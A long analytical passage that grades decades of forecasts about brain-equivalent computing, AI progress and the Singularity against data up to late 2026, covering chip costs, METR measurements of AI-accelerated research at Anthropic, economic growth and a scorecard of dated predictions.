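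Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, calculated the average performance per dollar of the AI chips sold in each quarter. To compare chips that use different number formats, it multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, giving bit-operations per second. At the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 1.4 trillion bit-operations a second. Dividing by 16 or 8 gives about 88 trillion 16-bit operations a second for $1,000, or 175 trillion 8-bit ones. Moravec's estimate for the brain was 100 trillion instructions a second. If one rough arithmetic operation counts as one instruction, computing reached his target at about the end of 2025, within the 2020s, as he had forecast in 1998.

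This result is less impressive because Epoch AI used the chips' maximum theoretical speed and left out the cost of the computers that house them. Buyers also can't get just $1,000 worth of such a chip, since a whole Nvidia H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025. On the other hand, US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so Moravec's $1,000 would be about $2,000 in today's money.

Graphics cards for home computers allow a more literal test. Nvidia's RTX 5080 launched in early 2025 at $999 and can perform about 56 trillion 32-bit floating-point operations a second (FLOP/s). Grace used a formula, fitted to real computers, that converts Moravec's target of 100 million MIPS to about 30 trillion FLOP/s. By that conversion, the card exceeded Moravec's target.

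The card then became more expensive. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026) put its US price in October 2026 at $2,200. At that price, $1,000 buys about 25 trillion operations a second, slightly below the target. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* explains that manufacturers had switched production from memory for graphics cards to more profitable memory for AI data centres. In Moravec's formula, the price of computing falls independently of AI, but in 2026 demand for AI more than doubled the price of computing at home.

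His forecast for cheap machines was also most wrong about memory. By his rule of one megabyte for each MIPS, a machine equal to a brain would have 100 million megabytes. The RTX 5080 can compute as fast as a brain, by his estimate, but it has only 16,000 megabytes, about one six-thousandth as much memory as his rule requires.

Moravec's 1998 forecast proved better than his more cautious 2009 one, probably because in 2009 he was looking at ordinary home processors. Much of the later progress came from graphics processing units (GPUs), video game chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once. Kurzweil had predicted that a new kind of computing would take over in this way.

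Both men were wrong to expect the doubling time to keep shrinking. AI programs had about 1,000 MIPS in 2000, and reaching 100 million MIPS by the end of 2025 takes a doubling every 19 months, the same as Nordhaus's average for the period after 1940. The chips themselves improved more slowly. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of GPUs used in AI research had doubled about every two years, and since 2023 the doubling time for AI chips has been 1.7 years. The rest of the gain came from switching to GPUs and from accepting less precise arithmetic.

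### Later estimates of the brain

Moravec's target might itself be wrong. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of answering the question. One method estimated the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do the same tasks. Another was Moravec's method of scaling up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate. A third used the brain's energy supply, since erasing a bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy.

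Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, ten times Moravec's figure, and found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. He gave Moravec's method less weight, partly because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells also implied that the retina does more computing than Moravec had estimated, though Carlsmith considered this weak evidence. He stressed that he was not a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists had reached no consensus.

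In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to copy a particular brain, which is harder than matching its abilities. Grace reports their estimates as 10^18 FLOP/s for a model of which neurons fire and when, and 10^22 FLOP/s for one that includes the cells' electrical behaviour in detail.

The next table shows the cost of enough AI chips to match each estimate, using Epoch AI's average for the end of 2025 and 16-bit numbers. The last column is based on the assumption that performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years.

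| Estimate | Operations a second | Cost of the chips | When $1,000 would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,100 | 2026 |
| Carlsmith, best guess | 10^15 | $11,000 | 2032 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | $230,000 | 2039 |
| Carlsmith, top of plausible range | 10^17 | $1.1 million | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing neurons | 10^18 | $11 million | 2049 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10^22 | $110 billion | 2071 |

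The dates given for a $1,000 computer to match a brain span 45 years, so nobody can say with confidence that one does now. The disagreement hardly matters for a large company, which can afford every figure in the table except the last. If computing power alone were enough to produce a mind, such a company should already have one.

### How computing became ability

Moravec expected people to write very efficient programs, but the strongest systems of 2026 are neural networks, which learn their abilities in training. A neural network consists of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a language model, engineers have it predict the next word in a text, measure how wrong the prediction was, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this for trillions of words.

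The amount of computing follows from the size of the network and the amount of text:

operations for training ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of words

Training a model takes six operations per weight for each word of text, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion words of text therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 operations. A computer that matched Moravec's estimate of the brain's power would take 1,900 years to train it. Finishing in three months would require about 7,700 such computers running at full speed.

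A trained model needs only about two operations per weight for each word, so one of Moravec's $1,000 computers could in principle run a model with 100 billion weights at 500 words a second. But even at one byte per weight, that model would fill 100 gigabytes, six times the memory of an RTX 5080. Companies therefore run their strongest systems in data centres, where they also train them, and people use them over the internet. Moravec had expected each robot to carry its own inexpensive computer.

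John Koza's warning about the amount of computation needed to find a program also applies to training. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a network needed about 10 billion operations to identify the object in a picture, and a billion times as many to learn how to do it.

Training also weakens the main objection to his forecast, McCarthy and Lanier's argument that faster computers would not produce better software. As Carlsmith points out, training uses computing power and data to produce software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. By 2020 researchers had found that a language model's errors fell along a smooth curve as they increased its size, its data and the computing used to train it. The curve is shallow, and each further improvement takes many times more computing than the last, much as Vinge's Murphy's Counterpoint predicted. Companies could still use the curve to plan, and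 for the first time a trend in hardware could help predict progress in software.

Dettmers (2015), a neural network researcher, described how sound ideas from the 1990s had been impractical until GPUs made computers fast enough. This supports Moravec's view that computing power set the pace of progress. Go, McCarthy's favourite example of a game that brute force could not master, gives some support to both Moravec and McCarthy. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing about five million games against itself. This required enormous computing power and a way of learning from those games that nobody had in 1998.

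Companies got most of their extra computing power by spending more. In Epoch AI's figures, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, after adjusting for inflation, while performance per dollar improved only 2.5 times. The computing power they bought each quarter therefore rose about fortyfold, or 5.3 doublings, and four of those doublings came from higher spending. In 1998 Moravec saw no point in such a rush, because spending a hundred times as much would bring the computing power only about six years sooner.

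### What the machines could do by late 2026

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures ability by how long a task takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reproduces a version of METR's chart on which the horizon at 80 percent success rises from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially and gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart.

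METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check. METR also tested models on work that takes judgement, and Newsroom America describes much weaker results. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. This pattern fits how companies train models, since a system can practise a task millions of times only if each attempt can be checked quickly.

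Work inside AI companies is messier than METR's tasks, and the horizons there are shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates in October ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing some of the code that runs finished models. Naam calculated that models met a stricter standard, 80 percent success, only for tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He concluded that the best-known charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work.

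Naam is right that a four-hour horizon on METR's tasks does not mean a model can be relied on to complete half a day of ordinary work. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while specialists can be up to ten times faster at work they know well. Even so, OpenAI's success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so performance on real work has also improved rapidly, from a lower starting point.

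Machines have gone much further in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. He produced it with the company's model Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. The hypothesis was one of hundreds of long-standing problems that people using AI had solved since September.

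The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alessandro Maria Masullo may also have found a proof, without using AI. Mathematicians are still checking his 900-page draft, which he had shown to colleagues months earlier. Moravec had used the EQP program's proof of the Robbins conjecture as an early sign of what faster machines could do, and his optimism about mathematical proof now looks restrained.

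Understanding AI also raises the possibility that such ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model able to prove the Riemann hypothesis might still struggle to plan a wedding. METR's results on judgement and the uneven success rates at OpenAI give this some support.

Robots are furthest behind his schedule. In his talk at Stanford in 2000, transcribed on organism.earth, he predicted that before 2010 people would be able to buy a vacuum cleaner that mapped the house by itself and emptied itself at a docking station, where someone would have to clear out the dust about once a month. Vacuum cleaners that map a home went on sale around 2010, and later models empty themselves, so this prediction was off by only a few years.

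He expected larger robots to follow, with arms to put things away, scrub surfaces and clean toilets. Perhaps as soon as 2010, these would develop into a "universal robot" with roughly the mind of a lizard, which could do any simple chore that someone had programmed. About ten years later, a robot with the mind of a mouse would learn from its successes and mistakes. The next generation would rehearse its actions mentally, and the last would reason abstractly. In 2026, robots that tidy houses and clean toilets are still not common in homes.

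Moravec expected machines to acquire abilities in roughly the order animals had, with abstract reasoning last, but they proved the Riemann hypothesis before they could do housework. His image of a rising flood was more accurate, because in it machines mastered theorem proving well before hand-eye coordination.

### The right date and the wrong machine

Grace's calculations can be used to test whether cheap hardware was all that had been missing. In 2015, renting the computing power that Moravec estimated a brain needed cost about $3 an hour. Around 2009, it had become cheaper than a person who earned $100 an hour. Grace also questioned his insistence on a $1,000 machine. A computer that could replace a worker paid $50 an hour for three years would be worth about $1 million, so employers should have started buying artificial workers more than a decade before his date, but none were for sale.

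This is good evidence for McCarthy's view that AI still needed new ideas, but it is not conclusive, because Moravec's estimate may be too low. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, a brain's worth of computing cost about $100 an hour in 2015, just as neural networks were beginning to succeed. But a defender of the hardware forecast who adopts Carlsmith's figure can no longer claim that $1,000 bought a brain's worth of computing in 2025.

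That match may be partly luck. If the brain did a hundred times more computing than Moravec thought, his date would move to the mid-2030s, but the AI systems of 2026 would be just as capable. Their ability depends on how much computing and data went into their training, and nobody chose those amounts by comparing them with a brain. The event he dated, a cheap machine matching a brain's computing power, did not cause the progress that happened around the same time.

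He was nevertheless right that better hardware made the progress possible. At 2000 prices, the computing power of the AI chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 would have cost about $6 quadrillion, some fifty times the world's annual output. Nobody has yet shown how to get anything like the AI abilities of 2026 from the computers that McCarthy thought were fast enough.

Moravec's 1974 plan matches the data centres better than any of his later forecasts do. He proposed a national effort costing billions of dollars, a million chips working together, and a growing computer that would serve as "a platform to evolve the algorithms". He had dropped the idea by the end of the 1970s because nobody was going to pay for it.

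## Whether thinking machines have sped up the pace of change

Half a century after Moravec's plan, companies did pay for such machines, and by late 2026 they could prove famous theorems. Vinge had expected the world to change beyond human understanding soon after computers surpassed human intelligence. Hanson and Max More had expected growth to continue, perhaps faster, in a world people could still understand. Enough has now happened to start comparing these expectations with measurements.

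### What each side should count

In 1998 Hanson suggested judging progress by growth in world output. Output covers nearly everything people pay for, and economists already measure it, but a technology can transform one field without changing the total much. Hal Finney thought output might be the wrong measure, because laboratories could produce ideas faster than society absorbed them. In a 1998 message, he also supposed that computers would contribute little to progress until they passed some threshold. That would explain why decades of faster computers had not sped up growth. But he did not say where the threshold was, so the idea is consistent with any number of years of ordinary growth.

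Vinge's signs, such as the automation of ever higher-level jobs, are easier to observe, but a slow transition would produce them too. He even allowed for a Singularity that nobody would recognize. In the gentlest version, people and machines grow into a single organism, and researchers could not distinguish this from ordinary history by any measurement. Vinge recalled that someone in the audience at an AI conference in 1982 had said this version happened centuries ago.

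For the pace of change to break from its past trend, faster research has to produce better researchers, who speed up research again, and the effects have to spread to other things that people make and do. The most useful evidence is therefore on how fast AI research is moving, whether it keeps getting faster, and whether output speeds up too.

### The pace of research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much AI speeds up AI research. Over 11 weeks, Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, and about 15 staff interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true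 figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The blogger thezvi quotes the conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, a newer name for Good's idea.

The estimate comes mainly from an index that combines the models' scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress in one. Much of the evidence comes from models the public has not seen. Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons for public models, and thezvi grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, with no lasting change of pace.

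METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of it. If so, AI accounts for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and other changes, such as better training methods, account for the rest.

The staff gave much higher figures for themselves. In informal polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR called these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and a faster employee does not mean an equally faster company. The two figures can still both be right. If AI makes 55 percent of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes half as long. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports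 that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

There are good reasons to be cautious about METR's result. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it was. A doubling on an index also depends on the scale its makers chose. Chess programs, for example, improve steadily when measured in Elo points but exponentially when measured by their odds of winning. An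 acceleration also need not come from AI doing research. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found a clear speed-up on several measures when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, in 2024. Epoch AI also thought the speed-up might be limited to tasks whose answers are easy to check.

Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to make its progress look fast, but exaggeration by the company probably doesn't explain METR's finding. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated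 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models carried little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this definition. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concluded from METR's findings that it already had. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), wrote more cautiously that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard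 to say exactly how much. He added that, by METR's account, AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

Several forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Thezvi puts the measured acceleration several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures that an AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

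### Whether the acceleration will continue

A doubled pace is a surge by More's standards. It would become a break only if the pace kept rising, and a single doubling could lead to very different futures. The next table extends METR's estimate in three ways. Each number is the pace of progress relative to the pace before October 2025.

| Date | The speed-up stops | The pace doubles every year | Each doubling takes half as long as the last |
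|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| October 2026 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| April 2027 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| July 2027 | 2 | 3.4 | 8 |
| October 2027 | 2 | 4 | infinite |
| October 2028 | 2 | 8 | – |

The last column is Yudkowsky's 1996 series with new numbers. Cotra draws a similar conclusion in her article's subtitle, that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The condition matters because one doubling is not enough to show which column the world is in. The columns will be hard to tell apart at first, since METR's range around its estimate of 2 ran from 1.3 to 3, which would include the April 2027 figures for both slower futures.

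The condition is that AI improves AI enough to make the next improvements come sooner. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this into three steps. Better AI has to supply more research labour. That labour has to increase the total research effort, which it may not do if there are too few computers for the experiments. The extra effort then has to produce better AI, which gets harder if the easy discoveries have already been made. Davidson asks whether the loop would accelerate even with a fixed amount of computing, because if it would not, it could go no faster than companies can build data centres.

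METR's findings made him much more confident about the first step, because a moderate improvement in the models had greatly increased the research labour they supplied. The findings changed his mind less about the second step. Research had roughly doubled in speed without running out of computing, which he thought ruled out the strongest claims about bottlenecks he had seen from economists. But he had always considered a later shortage more plausible. Some methods may also work only in very large models, and researchers could not discover those by doing more small experiments. He came to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but still thought an intelligence explosion was "far from inevitable".

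METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing or data would be a major bottleneck over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this assessment, and had changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times as it received more information.

Economists tend to put more weight on the last step. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, by the economics writer Noah Smith, summarizes the work of Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. Garicano and Imas agree that AI progress has sped up, but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before. From an economic model of self-improvement that they fitted, they also concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Hanson made the same argument in 1998, and it now has data from AI research behind it. In September Ramez Naam had also argued that returns were diminishing, and added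 that there was no sign yet of accelerating progress. METR's data weakened that second claim within two months.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, expects AI models to improve at AI research as they have at mathematics. In 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026 a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research also has many results that anyone persistent enough could reach. His argument is good for the parts of the research that a computer can check quickly, such as making a program run faster. It is weaker for ideas that researchers can test only by training a large model, because each attempt takes far more time and money than a wrong guess in mathematics.

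### Why world output has not followed

World output grew by a little over 3 percent in both 2024 and 2025, about the same as the 3.4 percent Hanson used in 1998. US output grew by between 2 and 3 percent in each year. There is no sign of a break in the trend in these totals, although most of the acceleration that METR measured came later.

Even a large advance in one field adds little to total output if people also need many other things. Suppose an economy divides its labour equally among ten kinds of work and needs all ten in fixed proportions. If machines take over one kind completely and the workers move to the other nine, output rises by only 11 percent. If machines take over five, output doubles, and if they take over nine, it rises tenfold. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few kinds of work. Slow growth while machines do mathematics and programming is therefore weak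 evidence about what will happen if they learn to do everything else. Growth should also be slow in the meantime if Hanson's argument about bottlenecks is right.

The Australian economist John Quiggin has made a version of this argument for two decades. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* because he thought it previewed most of the current debate. People whose lives centred on computers felt that technology was racing ahead, he wrote, but elsewhere progress had "slowed to a crawl". He could download shelves of books in minutes, when his great-grandfather had only the telegraph for messages, but his review copy had taken six weeks to arrive from the United States, as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier,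 often at lower speeds. He also thought no recent product of biotechnology had mattered as much as penicillin or the contraceptive pill.

Kurzweil answered that slow transport would not matter once people could assemble goods from atoms on the spot or send their minds as data. Quiggin was unconvinced, and the nanotechnology this requires still does not exist. The subtitle of Quiggin's 2026 version, "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", is harder to defend after that autumn's results in mathematics. But his argument about growth does not depend on that claim. He accepts that AI may transform mathematics and programming, but doubts that this is enough to transform the economy.

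Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, explained what he thinks will decide the matter. As computing gets cheaper, people buy more of it. The elasticity of demand, *e*, measures how much more, in percent, for each 1 percent fall in price. If *e* stays constant, total spending on computing changes in proportion to:

price^(1 − *e*)

If the elasticity *e* is exactly 1, spending on computing stays the same however far the price falls. If the price falls to a millionth of its starting level, an elasticity of 0.9 reduces spending to a quarter, and an elasticity of 1.1 quadruples it. At 1.5, spending rises a thousandfold. An industry that starts with more than a thousandth of the economy can't grow that much unless the rest of the economy grows enormously too. Quiggin notes that the elasticity has stayed close to 1 for decades, so information technology's share of the economy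 has hardly changed despite the huge fall in prices.

He thinks superintelligent agents might make AI grow so fast that it takes over the economy, or AI might transform a few fields and leave most others largely unaffected. In the second case, investors will lose most of the money they have put into data centres. In late November 2026 he thought the second outcome looked "a bit more plausible" but that nobody could be sure. The past elasticity is good evidence about computers that people use as tools, but weaker evidence about machines that could replace workers, because employers would pay for those out of the much larger sum they spend on wages.

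Company revenue is the economic measure that has changed most. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Todd pointed out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total, the total's doubling time shrinks even if neither company's growth speeds up. For example, if one company starts nine times as large as the other and they grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year respectively, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

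If the AI industry keeps growing at such rates, world growth must rise noticeably within a few years; otherwise the industry's growth must slow. An industry that produces 0.1 percent of world output and grows eightfold in a year adds 0.7 percent to the total. If it grows eightfold again the next year, it adds another 5.6 percent of the original total. Revenue overstates what an industry adds to output, since some of it pays for other industries' products, but this would delay the effect only slightly.

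The evidence on jobs is mixed. Anthropic's engineers now mostly direct and review code that Claude has written, which is what Vinge meant by the automation of higher-level work. But the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, points to a *Wall Street Journal* report that some large employers were modestly increasing their staff again after holding back. Some executives cited the costs and limitations of AI, and others wanted to rehire people after layoffs. This hiring is evidence against the mass unemployment Vinge predicted, but not against faster research, which needs very few people. Marcus went through the usual definitions of the singularity in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* and found that none had been met. In his view, people could still switch the machines off, had not merged with them and could still see some way into the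 future.

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached the opposite conclusion about the same year. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes his view that the Singularity has already started and is "just wildly unevenly distributed". Aaronson still unloads the dishwasher, but he does not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. His test is whether the news of September 2026 would have looked to him like the beginning of a Singularity if he had seen it twenty years earlier, and he is sure that it would. This is a fair way to keep people from changing the standard as events unfold. But a surge would also have surprised him, so the test cannot distinguish one from a Singularity. Aaronson and Quiggin largely agree that mathematics has changed beyond recognition and that housework has not.

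Mathematics is also the best place to look for Finney's gap between discovery and absorption. Computers have so far narrowed part of that gap by letting independent groups confirm Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, while mathematicians were still checking Masullo's draft. But absorbing a proof also means learning from it, and people cannot do that any faster than before.

### Readings that would separate the positions

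The table shows what each outcome should look like over the next several years. The boundaries for world output are rough. The highest is based on growth of 41 percent a year, a rate Hanson doubted would be fast enough for Vinge.

| Measure | Levelling off | Surge | Break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress | Falls back towards its level before October 2025 | Stays high or rises steadily | Doubles in less and less time, even without more computing |
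| AI research | People still make the main discoveries | AI does most of the work and people direct it | AI does all of it, and each generation designs the next sooner |
| Computing's share of the economy | Flat or falling | Rises for some years, then settles | Keeps rising until it is most of the economy |
| Growth of world output | About 3 percent a year or less | 5 to 10 percent a year | Above 40 percent a year and still rising |

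The pace of AI research should provide the earliest evidence. If it is still about twice the old rate in late 2028, the hyperbolic column of the earlier table will be wrong and the yearly doubling will be very doubtful. Evidence from economic output will take longer. Max More expected companies to take years to reorganize, so 3 percent growth in 2028 would be strong evidence against a break but very weak evidence against a surge. A single year of fast growth would not prove much either. World output grew by more than 6 percent in 2021 because it had shrunk the year before.

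A slower pace could also be deliberate. In September 2026, while METR was still collecting its data, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. If companies or governments act on that, progress may slow, and the readings will no longer show how fast it could have gone. To tell a deliberate slowdown from diminishing returns, outsiders would need to know how much computing and labour the companies were still putting into research, and how much improvement they got for it. Those are largely the figures that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

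## How the forecasts score, and what that says about long-range technology forecasting

Enough of the deadlines have passed to start grading the forecasts. The table lists the main ones by due date, quoting the forecaster where the wording is short enough. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) contains two of them. "Open" means that the deadline is still ahead and the event has not clearly happened.

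| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1990 | A computer beats the world chess champion | 1998 | Met in 1997 |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Failed |
| Clemmensen, 1990s | A superintelligence emerges from the internet | May 2006 | Failed |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | List of predictions for 2009 | 2009 | Mixed; graders disagree |
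| Moravec, 1998 | Robots move and perceive as well as a lizard | 2010 | Failed |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Medicine "adding more than a year every year" to life expectancy | 2011 | Failed |
| Drexler, 1995 | First molecular assembler (best guess) | 2015 | Failed |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | List of predictions for 2019 | 2019 | Mostly failed |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain | 2019 | Failed by his own estimate of the brain |
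| Vinge, 1993 | "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" | March 2023 | Disputable |
| Huebner, 2005 | Innovation per person falls to the level of the Dark Ages | 2024 | Failed |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Scanners able to capture a whole human brain in detail | 2025 | Failed |
| Moravec, 1998 | Brain-level hardware "in cheap machines in the 2020s" | 2029 | Met by his own estimate of the brain |
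| Kurzweil, 1999 | A full artificial mind | 2029 | Open |
| Kapor, 2002 | No computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | 2030 | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | A case for superhuman AI in "the first third of the next century" | 2033 | Open |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Runaway growth in computer research, given steady spending | 2036 | Open |
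| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity | 2045 | Open |
| Moravec, 1999 | Human-level robots | 2050 | Open |

Twelve of these dates have passed, and only the chess forecast clearly came true. Moravec's hardware forecast came true about four years early. Both were about how well or how cheaply computers calculate. The forecasts about robots, molecules and bodies did much worse.

Good gave his forecast only a better-than-even chance, so a single miss does not show that he was careless. In the same year, 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon made a bolder forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

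Vinge expected only the means of creating superhuman intelligence to exist by March 2023. OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 that month, and companies built the systems of 2026 with similar methods and far more computing, so a generous grader could say he was right. A stricter grader would count against him that he also expected the human era to end shortly afterwards. His second forecast was that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, and he was right that it would not come before 2005. The machines of late 2026 have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, but METR still found them worse than people at work that takes judgement. Vinge never described a test for "greater than human intelligence", so even in 2031 people may disagree about whether he was right.

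Kurzweil was more specific about 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he thought the events of the early 2030s would be too small to count as the Singularity. He chose the mid-2040s because the computing capacity produced each year would then be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. By Epoch AI's sales figures and Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing capacity, the AI chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 matched about 260,000 brains. To meet his condition, yearly production would have to double more than 42 times in under twenty years, or about every five and a half months. Production doubled almost that fast between 2023 and 2025, but mostly because companies spent more, and after about nine more doublings chips would cost as much as the whole world produces. If prices keep improving at the recent rate, the remaining doublings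 would take until the 2080s.

### Molecules, bodies and brains

Drexler's circle rarely gave dates for nanotechnology, but in a 1995 *Wired* poll Drexler guessed that engineers would build the first molecular assembler in 2015. Nobody has built one yet. Kurzweil predicted that lattices of carbon nanotubes would be a common kind of computer circuit in 2019, but chips are still made of silicon.

Kurzweil's life-expectancy forecast failed for reasons that were evident when he made it. Dan Luu (2022), a programmer who graded several well-known futurists, points out that Kurzweil assumed life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually. The actual gain was about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. US life expectancy was about 77 years in 2001 and 79 in 2024. According to Luu, Kurzweil had moved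 his forecast date to 2029 by 2016.

No forecast of uploading has clearly failed yet, because most were for later in the century. Hanson gave it a hundred years. But the steps towards it are behind schedule. *'Human' machines*, a Christian Science Monitor review of Kurzweil's 1999 book, reports that he expected scanners with enough resolution and speed to capture an entire human brain by 2020 to 2025. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. The review also says he expected most people to have neural implants in the 2020s to improve their senses, memory and creativity, but implants are still for people with disabilities.

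### Sceptics who gave dates

Most sceptics gave no dates, so nobody can grade their predictions, and a list of dated forecasts makes the believers look worse by comparison. One exception is Jonathan Huebner, who extended his curve of innovations per person and told *New Scientist* in 2005 that the rate would fall to that of the Dark Ages in 2024. His forecast appears wrong under any plausible way of counting innovations.

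In 2002 Mitch Kapor, the software entrepreneur who had helped to fund Foresight, bet Kurzweil $20,000, for charity, that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. They agreed in advance that three judges would each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, so this forecast will be easier to settle than most of the others.

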